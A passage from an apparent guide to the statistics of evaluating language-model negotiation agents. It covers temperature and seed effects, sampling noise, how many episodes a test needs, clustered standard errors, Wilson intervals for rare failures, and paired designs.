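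Newer models have the same difficulty. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a game where one player wins more by matching the other's choice and the other wins more by not matching. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one particular option. In equilibrium, this shouldn't change how often the first player picks that option, because the right frequency is the one that keeps the opponent guessing. With the largest prize, the models picked it in 95 to 99.7% of replies instead of 50%. (In the original experiment, 96% of people did the same.)

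A scorer can distinguish deliberate randomising from noise by changing the payoffs. If an agent randomises by design, the frequencies of its demands should then move as the theory predicts. Observing frequencies without changing the payoffs is not enough, because an agent that demands 60 a third of the time by design produces the same episodes as one that does so by accident.

Foster also found that apparent randomness can come from the prompt. When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either option, the three commercial models each chose the option listed first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Each option was listed first in half the prompts, so the overall split was close to 50–50 and looked random. But repeated runs of any one prompt would have shown almost no sampling noise.

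Two such agents in the 60/40 game would average 70% if the scorer shuffled the options separately for each agent, 40% if both prompts used the same shuffled order, and zero if both always listed 60 first. The effect on real demands may be smaller, since order mattered less in Foster's tests when the payoffs favoured one option, but shuffling the two prompts separately takes no extra work.

Giving models a tool that returns random numbers made them follow requested probabilities much more closely. But most remained exploitable in the game because they still chose the wrong probabilities.

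### Temperature 0 and shared seeds

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one at random according to its probability. The **temperature** setting adjusts these probabilities. Values below 1 favour the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the likeliest one. Temperature 0 often appeals to scorers because it makes results look stable.

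Setting the temperature to 0 changes what the episodes measure. Suppose two copies of a model play the 60/40 game, and each demands 60 dollars with probability 0.6. Both demand 60 in 36% of episodes, exactly one does in 48%, and neither does in 16%, so their average efficiency is 60.8%. At temperature 0, if each demand is a single token, both copies always demand 60 and get nothing.

A related problem arises when two copies share a **random seed**, the number from which a computer generates its sequence of random choices. Copies with the same prompt and seed make the same draws, so both demand 60 or both demand 40.

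| Chance that each copy demands 60 | Efficiency with separate random choices | At temperature 0 | With a shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 80.0% | 80% | 53.3% |
| 49% | 70.8% | 80% | 40.8% |
| 51% | 69.2% | 0% | 39.2% |
| 60% | 60.8% | 0% | 32.0% |

The policies in the middle two rows are almost identical. Their scores differ by less than two points with separate random choices, but by 80 points at temperature 0. A developer who trained a model slightly and retested it at temperature 0 might conclude that the training had ruined it.

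Temperature 0 can also make an agent look better or worse than it is, depending on its opponent. An agent that always demands 60 dollars gets nothing against a copy of itself, but gets 60 dollars every time against an opponent that has learned to expect that demand and yields.

Shared seeds are harder to notice. Each copy still demands 60 with its usual frequency, so its own record looks normal, and only the combination of demands is wrong. In an ordinary negotiation, the buyer's and seller's prompts differ, and the same seed won't make them write the same words. Separate seeds are still the safe choice. Wang notes that lowering the temperature changes a model's average score but fixing the seed does not. With two agents, this holds only if their seeds are independent of each other. (Reusing seeds across the models being compared is a different practice, and can save episodes.)

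Miller's warning about temperature concerns questions with a single-token answer. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to 0 raises every chance above one half to 1 and lowers every chance below one half to 0. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run stays the same, and repeating questions can no longer reduce it. The average score can also shift. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 67% to 75%, although the model itself has not improved. Miller recommends changing the temperature only to study the model at the new setting.

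Wang observed this trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. Sampling noise was larger than the variation between questions at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but their total stayed about the same. In two-player games, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares play at temperature 0.7 with play that always takes the most likely option. In one game, a 70-billion-parameter model's distance from equilibrium averaged 0.56 with sampling and 0.74 without it. For two other models in the same game, the distance differed by at most 0.02, so a scorer has to measure the effect for each model.

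When a model reasons before it answers, running it at temperature 0 may not produce its most common demand. The model picks the most likely token at each step, and those tokens can lead to a conclusion that it reaches in only a minority of sampled runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each TERMS-Bench episode once at temperature 0, so their ranking applies to the models at that setting. A client whose agent runs at another temperature needs a test at that temperature. Foster found that some commercial models accept no temperature setting, so repeated runs are the only option for them.

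### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

A scorer who accepts these drawbacks may still not get the same result twice. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A computer that repeats the same additions in the same order gets the same answer, so rounding alone doesn't explain the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which is that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026)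 explains that this difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. A different word in an early offer can then change the rest of the negotiation.

The same rounding errors affect sampled text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they matter for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A demand made with probability 0.6 falls in that range. In the 60/40 game, two copies at temperature 0 that were almost indifferent between the demands might even make different ones because their requests were processed in different batches. They would then score 100% for a reason unrelated to bargaining.

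Fixing a seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets users set a seed and gives them a code for tracking changes to its system, but warns that identical requests may still produce different results. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can use software that gives identical results regardless of how requests are batched.

The remaining variation can be large enough to matter. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a study in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents on 500 software problems, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Even at temperature 0, an agent's overall score had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points between runs. A scorer of negotiations can check for the same problem by running a few scenarios repeatedly at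 temperature 0, where any differences must come from the computing system or the tools.

### How large the sampling noise is

The largest set of measurements comes from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. He subtracted one model's score from the other's on each question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. The sampling noise doesn't cancel, because each model's answers are sampled separately, and it was usually the larger source of error in these comparisons. On the MATH500 test, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to sampling.

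Coding agents can vary even more on a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had three agents, each using two language models, improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of the six combinations 52 times and scored the results by how often the program ranked a delayed flight above a punctual one. After they excluded runs that broke the rules, a typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, which was larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

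These results may not carry over to negotiations. Wang states that all his data come from tests of correctness, and Mustahsan and colleagues studied only question answering and search. In those tests, one agent's random choices affect one answer. In a negotiation, each agent responds to what the other happened to say, so an unlucky phrase in the first message can alter every later offer, but many different conversations can also end at the same price.

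When two agents negotiate, some of the noise comes from neither agent's choice alone. In the mixed equilibrium of the 60/40 game, the pair's average efficiency is 66.7% when A demands 60 and 86.7% when A demands 40. A's choice alone accounts for 10% of the variance in efficiency, and B's accounts for another 10%. The other 80% comes from how the two demands combine. Making one agent more predictable could therefore raise or lower the total noise, depending on how the other agent plays, and measuring a model's noise on its own does little to predict how noisy its negotiations will be.

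Simple games give evidence closer to bargaining. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 written dilemmas in which two parties each make one choice, and repeated 278 of them five times with 13 of the models at temperature 1. On average, 92% of the runs matched the most common result for that dilemma and model. The paper compares this with 50% for a coin flip, but a better baseline is 69%, the average share of five fair coin flips that match their own majority. The models' choices were still much steadier than chance.

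Most of the variation in such games therefore comes from the scenario, unlike in Wang's paired comparisons. This is partly because Wang's subtraction removes differences in difficulty, and may also be partly because a single choice leaves less room for chance than a long answer. If each of ten moves in a negotiation had a 92% chance of being the usual one, all ten would be the usual ones only 43% of the time.

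The 60/40 game resembles **Chicken**, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other swerves and disastrous if neither does. When each model played a copy of itself, both swerved in 77% of the Chicken dilemmas. Models this cautious would seldom both demand 60. But crashes rose from 6% to 26% when Cobben and colleagues told six models that the other party had promised to swerve, and to 38% when they told them that a binding contract required it. Each side expected the other to yield, so both went straight. Adding a round of messages to a demand game may therefore produce more impasses, even with the same models and payoffs.

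In another type of dilemma, both parties gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Copies of the same model agreed in 47% of these cases, slightly below the 50% expected from random choices. Pairs of different models agreed about six percentage points more often, because copies tend to insist or give way at the same time. Testing a model only against itself can therefore make it look worse at coordinating than it would be in a market with different models.

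In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games at temperature 1, including a demand game with a full range of possible demands. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41% of the total on average. Across the tested pairings of different models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51%. If two agents always demanded 41%, their demands would never exceed the total, but they would leave 18% of the money unclaimed. At 32%, they would leave 36%.

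Averages like these don't show how much the demands varied from run to run. An average of 41% could come from an agent that always demands 41% or from one that usually demands 35% and sometimes 65%, and only the second could clash with its copy. Affonso ran the nine most advanced models once in each condition, which is too few runs to tell these cases apart for a given opponent. Clashes did occur in Yao and colleagues' resource-sharing game.

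## Choosing the number of episodes

The number of episodes a test needs depends on how much the results vary and how precise the answer has to be. In the mixed equilibrium of the 60/40 game, efficiency averages 80%. Its standard deviation (SD), which measures how far single results typically lie from the average, is about 30 percentage points.

### From a spread to a number

If the scorer repeated the whole test, the average would change too, though by less than single results do. The standard deviation of the average is its **standard error**, and for n independent episodes it equals SD/√n. When n is large, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in 95% of tests. A 95% interval of plus or minus h points therefore requires

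n = (1.96 × SD / h)²

episodes. In the 60/40 game, an interval of ±3 points needs about 380 episodes. An interval of ±1.5 points needs four times as many, about 1,520. These are feasible episodes. If a third of the scenarios are infeasible, as in Bergemann and colleagues' listings, the scorer has to run 570 episodes to get 380 that count.

Comparing two agents takes more episodes, because both averages are uncertain. Suppose the scorer replaces one agent in the pair with a new model, runs a separate set of episodes, and reports a change if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The **power** of this test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power, the difference must be 2.8 times its own standard error, of which 1.96 guards against false alarms and 0.84 against misses. To detect a difference of d points, each agent needs

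n = 2 × (2.8 × SD / d)²

episodes. For a 5-point difference in the 60/40 game, that is about 560 each. With only 380 each, both averages have intervals of ±3 points, but the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 6 points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the same rule to changes in a model's behaviour after further training. Kaplan notes that 90% power makes the smallest detectable difference 1.16 times as large, so detecting 5 points with that power would take about 750 episodes each.

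For an impasse rate p, p(1 − p) replaces SD². Ten episodes per seller were too few to distinguish the seller that demands $50, which has an impasse rate of 50%, from the one that demands $30, which has a rate of 30%. About 90 episodes per seller would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

Ranking 13 models involves comparing 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about four apparent differences. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 78, which raises the number of episodes needed from 560 to about 1,290. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for these calculations, to reanalyse published scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After a similar correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance.

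### Finding the spread before the test

Before running any episodes, the scorer can estimate the standard deviation for these formulas from a published interval. Zhang and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.6's average share of the surplus as 69.4%, plus or minus 1.4 points, over 1,200 feasible episodes. Dividing 1.4 by 1.96 and multiplying by √1200 gives a standard deviation of about 25 points. About 95 similar feasible episodes would then be enough for a margin of ±5 points. But distinguishing Claude from GLM-5.1, which was 0.8 points behind, would take roughly 17,000 feasible episodes for each model if they played separate sets.

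The standard deviation of 25 points is for one agent's share of the surplus, which varies with the price. When price is the only issue, the pair's efficiency in each episode is either 0 or 100%, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of feasible episodes that end in a deal. Claude closed 99.3% of feasible episodes, which gives a standard deviation of 8 points, and GPT-4o-mini closed 52.2%, which gives 50 points. A scorer who uses a standard deviation from an earlier test has to check that it was measured for the same score and for agents that bargain about equally well.

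The ratio of the totals needs its own formula because the surplus in the denominator also varies. If G is the joint gain in an episode, S the available surplus and W the ratio of the totals, the standard error is approximately

SD(G − W × S) / (√n × average S).

In the one-demand example with a demand of 50 dollars, W, the ratio of the totals, is 75%, and estimating it to within ±3 points takes about 710 episodes. The mean of the ratios is 50% and would take about 1,070. W needs fewer episodes because the impasses occur where little is at stake. It would need more in a test set where a few scenarios hold most of the money.

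When no earlier test is similar enough, the scorer can run a pilot, though a small one gives only a rough estimate. In the 60/40 game, impasses are a ninth of the episodes but contribute 80% of the variance. Thirty pilot episodes will contain three or four impasses on average, but sometimes one or seven. The number of episodes calculated from the pilot will therefore typically be wrong by about 40%. It is safer to plan for a larger spread than the pilot shows.

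### Dividing the budget between scenarios and repeats

So far every episode has counted as a separate draw. In practice a scorer can spend the next episode on a new scenario or on another run of an old one. With N scenarios run K times each, the variance of the average is

(scenario variance)/N + (sampling noise)/(N × K).

Repeating each scenario reduces only the second term. If scenario averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for a test with 20 scenarios cannot fall below ±4.4 points, however many times the scorer runs each one.

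Scenarios usually cost more than repeats, though, because someone has to choose the goods, set both sides' values and check that the prompt makes sense. For a given precision, the total cost is proportional to

(scenario variance + sampling noise/K) × (cost of a scenario + K × cost of an episode).

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on K. One is the scenario variance times the cost of an episode times K, which rises with K. The other is the sampling noise times the cost of a scenario divided by K, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

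K = √[(cost of a scenario / cost of an episode) × (sampling noise / scenario variance)].

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between scenarios and 28 points between runs of one scenario, and that writing a scenario costs as much as running five episodes. The variances are 100 and 784, so K = √(5 × 7.84), or about 6. For an interval of ±3 points, the choices compare as follows, with total cost measured in episodes:

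| Runs per scenario | Scenarios needed | Episodes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 378 | 378 | 2,268 |
| 3 | 155 | 465 | 1,240 |
| 6 | 99 | 594 | 1,089 |
| 10 | 77 | 770 | 1,155 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

Running each scenario six times uses more episodes than running each once, but costs less than half as much. The exact number matters little, since any from three to ten comes within 14% of the lowest cost. If a program generates scenarios at almost no cost, the formula gives a number below one, and the scorer should run each scenario once.

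The example assumes much more sampling noise than tests of other skills often have. On a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) puts the sampling noise at 0.28 times the variance between problems, so repeating problems is worthwhile only when adding a new one takes more resources than about 3.5 attempts. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It got full credit on 42 tasks every time, on two tasks four times out of five, and never on the other six. Only about 7% of the variance in full credit came from differences between attempts at the same task, and the researchers learned little more about the average from five runs than they would have from one.

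Nobody has published the same split for a large set of negotiations, so a scorer has to measure it. In the programming study, a pilot with two or three runs on half the problems predicted the split on the other half fairly well. Its estimate of the share of variance that came from differences between problems was off by 0.09 to 0.11 on average.

Additional episodes can also be used to vary the prompt wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed number of calls among questions, prompt versions and repeats on a multiple-choice test. About 80% of the variance came from the questions, so the best plan was to add questions until they ran out, then add new versions of the prompt. Adding these versions roughly halved the error. A scorer who has run out of scenarios could likewise vary the order in which the prompt lists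 the terms before repeating the same prompt.

Adding scenarios doesn't make up for having only one counterpart; only adding counterparts does. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests in which a language model marks the answers. Each judge may favour particular systems, and adding judges reduces that error while adding questions doesn't. The counterpart plays a similar part in a negotiation test.

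### What a single run of each scenario leaves out

One run per scenario is enough to estimate the average score and, if the scenarios are a random sample, to calculate a confidence interval for the average over new scenarios. It doesn't show whether a scenario that failed would fail again. This limitation matters most when the scenarios are the whole population, such as a firm's twenty monthly contracts, because variation between runs is then the only source of error.

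*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines this case with a fixed list of tasks and a fixed number of planned runs for each. If all the runs of each task would agree, one run per task gives exactly the right score. But the scorer can't know that they would agree, so a valid interval has to stay wide. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once, repeat a random subset, and count how often the two runs disagree. For 880 programming tasks, they used 1,100 runs by repeating 220 of the tasks. In 15 of 16 cases, their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs chosen at random, typically by 31%.

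The same design suits a negotiation test with a tight budget. If 55 of 220 scenarios get a second run and all 55 pairs agree, the scorer has good evidence that sampling noise is small and can spend the remaining money on more scenarios. The scorer has to choose which scenarios to repeat before seeing any results, because if only the failures are repeated, some will succeed the second time by luck and inflate the average.

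### The error from counting repeats as independent

A common mistake is to run 20 scenarios 50 times each and report an interval based on 1,000 episodes. With the standard deviations in the worked example, that interval would be ±1.8 points, but the correct interval for new scenarios is ±4.7 points. The narrower interval, if labelled "95%", would contain the true average only about 56% of the time.

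Medical researchers meet the same problem when they assign whole schools or villages to a treatment, since pupils in one school resemble each other. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, give the standard correction. If ρ is the intraclass correlation and each group has K members, the variance of the average is larger by the **design effect**,

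1 + (K − 1) × ρ.

In the example, ρ is 100/884, or 0.113. With 50 runs per scenario, the design effect is 6.5, so the 1,000 episodes are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. The better plan has 594 episodes, with six runs per scenario, and these are equivalent to 379 independent ones.

A scorer doesn't need to know ρ to get the interval right. If every scenario has the same number of runs, it is enough to average the runs of each scenario, take the standard deviation of those averages, and divide by √N. This is the **clustered standard error**. When the numbers differ, Miller gives a general version. If y is the result of one episode, ȳ the average of all n episodes and SE the ordinary standard error, the clustered one is the square root of

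SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different episodes i and j from the same scenario. If runs of the same scenario tend to be good or bad together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. If someone makes ten negotiation scenarios from one by changing the prices or names, those ten also belong in one group, even though no two prompts are identical. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and computed the intervals by resampling whole questions with all their wordings.

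With few groups, even the clustered formula gives intervals that are too narrow. Replacing 1.96 with a multiplier from the t-distribution helps, because that distribution allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 scenarios and 2.78 for five, though with five the interval will probably be too wide to be useful.

A scorer can check the whole procedure by comparing an agent with itself. Kaplan ran every model twice on the same questions and compared the two runs as if they were different models. On one set of questions, two of 40 comparisons showed a "significant" difference, as expected from a 5% false-alarm rate. Kaplan also found that the same model's results differed by up to about three points between server set-ups. If scorers run one agent this week and its rival next month, some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the servers.

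### Failures that have not happened yet

If an agent fails in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent's failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance. More generally, a test of n episodes has about a 5% chance of showing no failures when the failure rate is 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. An agent with no failures in 300 episodes could therefore still fail once in a hundred. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the scorer needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

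The ordinary interval is useless here, because a sample with no failures has a standard deviation of zero. In Zhang and colleagues' results, twelve models each made no deals in 600 infeasible episodes, and the published interval is 0.00 plus or minus 0.00. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%. Qwen3.6-Plus made one such deal, and its interval of 0.17% plus or minus 0.33 percentage points includes negative rates.

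Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions each. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the figure of 1.96 for large samples.) The ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and did worse with fewer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the **Wilson interval**. For an observed rate p and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

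[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. The interval therefore doesn't shrink to zero width when the sample has no failures.

| Impasses observed | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
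|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 28% |
| 1 of 20 | −5 to 15% | 1 to 24% |
| 0 of 300 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 1.3% |
| 15 of 300 | 2.5 to 7.5% | 3.1 to 8.1% |

For 300 clean episodes, the Wilson limit is 1.3%, while the rule of three gives 1%. They differ because the Wilson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.

These figures all assume independent episodes. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the strongest tier of models accepted no unprofitable contracts in 720 negotiations, which suggests a rate below 0.4%. But those negotiations repeat only 16 combinations of demand, first mover and patience, so they show little about other combinations. If failures belong to particular scenarios, the relevant sample size is the number of scenarios. An agent with no failures in 20 scenarios run 50 times each could still fail every time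 in 14% of all scenarios.

### Rare losses that are very large

An unprofitable deal or a threat carried out can reduce efficiency below zero, though an impasse can't. Suppose an agent scores 90 in 199 episodes out of 200 and −1,000 in the other, for a true average of 84.6. A test of 100 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the average is exactly 90, with no variation. If the loss happens once, the average is 79.1. A test of this size therefore always misses the true average by more than 5 points.

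The error can reverse the ranking of two agents. A second agent that always scores 87 is better on average, but it would rank lower in 61% of tests with 100 episodes. A test needs about 600 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once, and about 2,500 for an interval of ±3 points.

Liang and Xu found four such mistakes in their 9,840 negotiations. In each, GPT-4o-mini had written a price per unit in the contract where the total payment belonged. They corrected the figures, which made sense for a study of bargaining. But if a firm had carried out such a contract as written, a seller might have received $45 for 80 units that cost it $2,400. A test of a few hundred episodes would probably have contained none of these contracts.

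When a sample shows no large loss, the scorer can still work out how much one might matter. The payoffs in the scenario give the worst possible result, and the rule of three gives the highest plausible rate. After 300 episodes that all scored 90, a loss to −1,000 could still happen 1% of the time, so the true average could be as low as

90 − 0.01 × 1,090 = 79.1.

If that is too low for the client, limiting what the agent may sign will probably help more than running more episodes. A program that rejects any contract worth less than the client's reservation value removes the unprofitable deals, and the scorer can then test the agent and the program together.

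### How large current tests are

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the most thorough study of repeated runs, collected the 60,000 programming attempts mentioned earlier. In each run, an agent attempted 500 software problems once each. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation between runs of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs (4,500 attempts) per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs (18,000 attempts).

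These numbers cover only sampling noise on the same 500 problems. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single attempt at a random problem has a variance of 0.226, and sampling noise accounts for about half of it. The other half comes from differences between problems, which more runs can't reduce, so an interval of about ±3 points remains for new problems of the same kind. Comparing two agents on the same problems can cancel some of the variance between problems.

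Two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical, but one run then searched narrowly and failed, while the other searched more widely and solved the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting two further figures from the repeats. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of problems in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. The first figure is useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but of little use to a client whose supplier has walked away. The second suits negotiation better because it measures how often five deals of the same kind would all close.

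Tests of negotiation differ a great deal in how they use their episodes. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 1,200 feasible scenarios and ran each once. Liang and Xu's main experiment gave each model 16 scenarios and ran each 15 times. With the standard deviations of the worked example (10 points between scenarios and 28 within them), and treating the scenarios as random draws, designs of these sizes would give the following 95% intervals:

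| Design | Episodes per agent | Interval for the same scenarios | Interval for new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 scenarios, 1 run each | 1,200 | ±1.6 | ±1.7 |
| 99 scenarios, 6 runs each | 594 | ±2.3 | ±3.0 |
| 16 scenarios, 15 runs each | 240 | ±3.5 | ±6.0 |

Liang and Xu chose their 16 scenarios to compare the effects of patience, demand and who moves first, and repeated runs suit that purpose. They don't claim that the 16 represent all supply contracts, and they tested other prices and probabilities in separate experiments. Zhang and colleagues' design is better for estimating an average over many situations.

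Smaller tests can still establish large effects. Li and colleagues found six impasses in 160 negotiations, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.7 to 7.9%, so the impasse rate is uncertain by a factor of more than four. Their main result, that only one of 154 agreements was Pareto optimal, doesn't depend on that rate and would hold even with a much larger error. By contrast, Liang and Xu cite a competition with 182,812 negotiations between agents written by 286 people, or about 1,300 per person. Because the same opponents recur, the number of different opponents also limits the precision.

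### A model report

To judge a score, a reader needs to know what it estimates (the **estimand**) and how many separate scenarios it is based on. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error next to every average. A negotiation report also needs each party's gain and the impasse rate, because the same efficiency can result from a few failures to agree or from many poor deals.

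A report of the results should list the worst outcomes individually, in dollars, with their transcripts available, because an average doesn't show them. It should also give separate counts of technical failures and of deals in infeasible scenarios.

The following report describes an invented test with the design from the worked example. The interval for impasses is a Wilson interval based on 379 independent episodes, the effective sample size of the 594 episodes.

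| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average efficiency when agent A sells to agent B, over feasible scenarios like those on a firm's list of equipment purchases |
| Conditions | Temperature 1, separate seeds, no deduction for delay, compared with the first-best |
| Scenarios and repeats, fixed in advance | 99 feasible scenarios drawn at random from the list, 6 runs each, 594 episodes |
| Technical failures | 3 time-outs, rerun and not counted as impasses |
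| Impasses | 53 of 594, or 8.9% (95% interval 6.4 to 12.2%) |
| Efficiency, as the mean of the ratios | 80.4% (95% interval 77.4 to 83.4%, clustered by scenario) |
| Division of the available surplus | Seller 45.1%, buyer 35.3%, lost 19.6% |
| Standard deviations | 10 points between scenarios, 28 points between runs of one scenario |
| Largest losses | $4,100, $3,850 and $3,200, all from impasses, two of them in the same scenario |
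| Deals that lost money for one party | None in 594 episodes. The true rate could be 0.5% if such deals occur at random, or they could be certain in up to 3% of scenarios |
| Infeasible scenarios, tested separately | No deals in 60 scenarios run once each, so the true rate could be 5% |

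## Learning more from each episode

The test in the model report needed 594 episodes to estimate one average to within ±3 points. Some of the variation in scores comes from the agents, and the rest is luck unrelated to them, such as how much a buyer happens to value the item. An evaluator who can cancel or subtract this luck needs fewer episodes for the same precision.

### Giving both agents the same scenarios

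In the one-demand example, a seller that always demands 50 dollars earns 25 on average, and one that always demands 30 earns 21. If each seller meets different buyers, one of them may simply meet richer ones. If both meet the same buyers, with the same private values, the evaluator can subtract one seller's gain from the other's for each buyer and average the differences. For two results A and B,

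Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is zero with separate buyers. Sharing buyers saves episodes if the covariance is positive, meaning the agents tend to do well in the same scenarios. Here the variances are 625 and 189 and the covariance is 225, so sharing buyers reduces the variance of the difference from 814 to 364. Detecting the 4-dollar difference with 80% power then takes about 180 shared buyers, instead of 400 separate buyers for each seller.

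If the two models' results have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, sharing scenarios multiplies the number of episodes needed by 1 − ρ. Sharing saves no episodes if the correlation is zero, and makes the comparison less precise if it is negative. For example, distinguishing Claude Opus 4.6 from GLM-5.1 would take roughly 17,000 episodes per model if the models had separate scenarios. The 1,200 episodes that Zhang and colleagues gave to both models would be enough only if the models' results had a correlation of about 0.93.

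Real correlations are probably lower. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a customer-service agent that talked to a simulated customer. The versions' results on the same task had correlations of 0.34 to 0.55, which would save between a third and a little over half of the episodes. Results from two unrelated models might be less correlated than those from versions of one agent.

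Sharing scenarios between agents doesn't reduce sampling noise. In the earlier worked example, the standard deviation was 10 points between scenarios and 28 within them. If both agents find exactly the same scenarios hard, sharing lowers the variance of the difference between their scores by only 11% with one run per scenario, from 1,768 to 1,568. With six runs per scenario, much of the sampling noise averages out, and sharing lowers the variance by 43%, from 461 to 261.

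Wang found that sampling noise usually dominates such comparisons, and gives similar figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. If two typical models answer separate sets of problems, with one answer per problem, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Giving both models the same problems lowers this threshold to 8 points, as does averaging repeated answers to each problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

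When two agents bargain with each other, the evaluator should also run each scenario with the roles swapped. Suppose agent A sells the camera to agent B for 62 dollars, with limits of 40 and 70 as before. A gains 22 dollars and B gains 8. After they swap roles and limits, B sells to A for 58, so B gains 18 and A gains 12. The seller gained more both times, but A gained 34 of the 60 dollars in total. The benchmark *PieArena* (2026) uses a similar design, in which each pair of models plays each scenario six times in each arrangement of roles, and each model moves first in half of those runs.

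### Sharing random numbers

Two models that face the same scenario still make their own random choices. An evaluator who controls how the models sample tokens can use the same random numbers for both, which is called **coupled token generation**.

One way to draw a token is to score every possible token and pick the one with the highest score. Each score is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution. This picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers at the same position in their answers, so if they assign the same probabilities, they pick the same token.

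For example, suppose seller A demands 50 dollars with probability 60% and otherwise 70, and seller B demands 50 with probability 70%. With separate random numbers, they make different demands in 46% of episodes. With shared numbers, they do so in only 10%, although each still demands 50 as often as before. The average difference between them is unchanged, and the evaluator can measure it with fewer episodes. (A and B share numbers across separate episodes, not within one negotiation, and the buyer has its own.)

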